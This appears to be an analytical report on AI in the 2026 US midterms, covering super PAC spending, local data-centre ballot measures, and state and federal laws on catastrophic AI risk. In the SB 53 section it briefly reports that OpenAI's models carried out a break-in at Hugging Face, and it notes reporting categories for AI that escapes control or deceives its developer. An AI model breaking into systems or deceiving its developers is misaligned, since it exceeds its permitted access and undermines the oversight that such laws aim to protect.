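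The table shows the results for candidates each group supported or opposed in the races that received the most attention. It leaves out the many safe seats where Leading the Future backed candidates.

| Group | Spending | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $24.7M by July, then about $10M on the general election | Supported Moskowitz (won) and Gomez (lost) | Supported Graham, Flint, Feely and Buckhout (all lost) |
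| Public First | $20.8M by July | Supported Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener (all won) | Supported Ricketts (won), De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer (all lost) |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.2M announced in early October | Opposed Gomez (lost) | Opposed Husted, Flint, Feely and Buckhout (all lost) |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5M announced in October | – | Opposed Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan (all lost) |

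The July figures come from White's publication, Citation Needed. Tomorrow Together's total combines two reported amounts. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported $2.5 million for two Senate races, and *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported $4 million for four House races.

Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on one Democratic contest in New York City. The candidates there included Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain a friendlier legislator.

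CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by July. That record is less impressive than it sounds, judging by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 92% of its 2026 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

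Leading the Future spent cautiously in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two allied super PACs spent $4.8 million on her behalf according to Sataua, or $3.2 million according to Gage. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

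Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won by about five points, so Gage slightly overstates the group's losses in writing that it lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Public First supported Moskowitz's Republican opponent, Scott Singer, with $857,426, so the industry's network beat the safety network in that race.

The Democrats Public First backed did well, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and its successor. The Republicans it backed mostly lost, which set back its plan to make AI safety a cause for both parties. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception, but Public First had spent only about $250,000 on him, in his primary.

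It is not entirely clear who funds Public First. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic, but Sledge reports that the company barred it from spending that money on elections. The non-profit then gave about $24 million to three super PACs, according to filings examined in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Because the non-profit does not have to name its donors, outsiders cannot tell whose money that was. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises this secrecy in a movement that asks AI companies to be open. Some donors are public, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

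### What the election results cannot show

Every candidate whom either Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Gage describes this as "11 for 11", but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the Associated Press had counted at least seven Senate seats changing hands by the next day, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

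The groups also chose their own targets, and they had good reason to choose Republicans who were already vulnerable. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing whatever anyone said about AI, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The real chance would be higher because a national wave moves races in the same direction. Researchers could learn more by comparing these nine with equally vulnerable Republicans whom the groups did not target.

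The wave cannot explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California who lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres. AI money may have hurt him, but so might a general swing to the left among Democratic voters.

Other wealthy donors did badly too. Gioino (2026), in *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"*, reports losses for the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas and for two billionaires who ran for office. Voters may therefore have been rejecting rich people's influence in general. That would suit organisers who treat AI as part of a struggle against corporate power, but safety advocates would learn little from it about their own issue.

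In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites from Politico's post-election report, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A few months earlier, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll had put AI among their top two issues. But a voter can have many major factors, and some may not have thought of AI as one until the pollster mentioned it. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so someone who cared only about data centres raising her electricity bill could have agreed.

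The populists have also had one success that did not depend on votes. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future in the autumn after pressure from tech workers. Guardrails Alliance, which had helped to organise such workers, says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic".

### What the advertisements were about

The two biggest networks rarely talked about AI in their advertisements. One arm of Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found that Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Some of the candidates they helped elect may support strict AI laws, but voters did not choose them for that reason.

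Candidates themselves were more willing to attack technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements on what it calls tech accountability in 136 races for Congress or governor. Democrats used the message in 125 of those races and Republicans in 28. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills.

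Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wanted Democrats to conclude that the message works. Its method also could not measure how common extinction warnings were, because its published list of search terms includes "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but neither "extinction" nor "superintelligence". Its researchers did find some candidates warning about AI's dangers. The contrast with living costs is still probably too large for the search terms to explain.

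A few candidates combined these concerns. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. He also wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Guardrails Alliance supported him. His victory shows that a populist can campaign for such a ban and win in a competitive state, at least in a Democratic wave, but not that the ban won him any votes.

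### Forty wins against data centres

Local votes on data centres are the clearest electoral success for people who oppose any part of the AI industry. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio. All went against the industry except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives a slightly higher count of 45.

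Some measures were strict. Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes the example of Edgewater, Florida, which wrote a ban into its city charter. Other measures were milder, and some of the questions Illinois voters answered were only advisory.

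The campaigns united people who rarely agree. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, published by the conservative-leaning Fox Business, Betz (2026) reports that voters worried about energy bills, land and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) describes anger about utility costs and pollution in a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. Neither Betz nor Mahoney lists extinction among voters' concerns.

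These votes are better evidence than the congressional results because people were voting on data centres, not on a party. But opponents had usually forced votes in places where opposition was already strong, so the results do not represent the country. Statewide polling still suggests that opposition is common. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

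Data-centre restrictions offer little to someone who fears superintelligence. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres, and a ban on large sites would slow AI development only if many more places adopted one. None of the reported restrictions covers what a company trains in a data centre.

### The two state laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risk from AI, which most candidates ignored. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns.

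The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Its listed causes include an AI model helping with biological or nuclear weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Large companies must also report on the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Leicht had feared that a coalition would let lawmakers ignore internal use.

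But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. It sets no minimum safety standard, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full requirements. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent such harm.

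The reporting duty also has gaps. OpenAI might not have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke.

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. Two of the sponsors had also worked on SB 1047. Wiener based much of the new bill on the report of an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. This resembles the route Leicht recommends, in which experts settle a modest policy before it becomes an election issue, although advocacy groups still had to campaign for SB 53.

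New York's RAISE Act shows more clearly what a coalition can and cannot protect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. The technology industry lobbied hard against it. More than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they linked to chatbots or social media, asked Governor Kathy Hochul in a letter to sign it unchanged.

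Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The final law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee the companies.

Parents supported the strongest version of the RAISE Act even though it did not regulate how chatbots treat children. The allies had not asked legislators to address their own concerns instead of catastrophic risk. The act became weaker because the governor wanted changes and was listening to the industry.

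### Federal bills and narrower laws

Congress had several bills on catastrophic AI risk before it in 2026. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy before release for testing, including for loss of control. Developers who did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Working on catastrophic risk did not stop Hawley and Blumenthal from also writing a bill to keep AI companions away from children.

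Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Mamdani's former campaign manager had warned safety advocates not to rely on Anthropic.

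The table compares these measures with some narrower ones.

| Measure | Main supporters | Duties aimed at catastrophic risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety and economic justice groups, Anthropic | Publish and follow a plan, report incidents | Law |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety groups, parents | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | Law, after amendments |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal tests before release | Proposed |
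| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre bill | Progressive Democrats | Limits on chip exports, undefined "safe" AI | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Outside evaluation, court orders in an emergency | Draft |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Both parties, victims of deepfakes | None | Law |
| SB 243 on companion chatbots (California) | State legislators from both parties, bereaved parents | None | Law |
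| Local data-centre measures | Residents | None reported | 40 of 41 went against the industry |

Narrow laws have generally passed more easily. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which passed the House 409 to 2, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. Families can sue companies that break this law, while SB 53 gives the public no similar right.

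A sympathetic subject does not guarantee a strict law, however. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a tougher bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, objecting that it might lead to a complete ban on their use by minors. As with SB 1047, he accepted the concern but vetoed the bill that would have restricted companies most.

### Has existential risk been crowded out?

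Leicht's prediction fits the election campaign fairly well. Candidates talked much more about bills, data centres and corruption than about superintelligence, and legislators may reasonably conclude that those are the promises voters will remember. But advertisers had to choose one short message for people who knew little about the subject, and that choice doesn't determine what the same politicians will put into a law.

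The state laws are evidence against the prediction. Parents, economic justice groups and safety groups supported measures aimed almost entirely at catastrophic risk, and nobody traded those clauses for provisions on jobs or chatbots. Safety advocates had drafted separate bills, which probably helped because allies could support the RAISE Act without giving up anything in their own bills.

Leicht mainly worried about bargains within a single bill, and the closest example supports his concern. Cruz's 2025 offer would have given some protection to the children's and musicians' laws but none to laws on advanced AI. It failed because Blackburn and her allies thought the protection was too weak. A more generous offer might have succeeded, and the coalition might then have left safety advocates to oppose preemption alone.

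The next Congress could face a similar choice. With Democrats in control of both chambers and Trump still in the White House, a federal AI law will probably have to offer something to each side. The industry still mainly wants Congress to override state AI laws. If a bill did that but spared state laws on child safety and data centres, as Trump's order proposed, many members of the coalition could accept it and keep the laws they care most about. The survival of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would then depend on whether parents and unions would reject a deal that already protected them.
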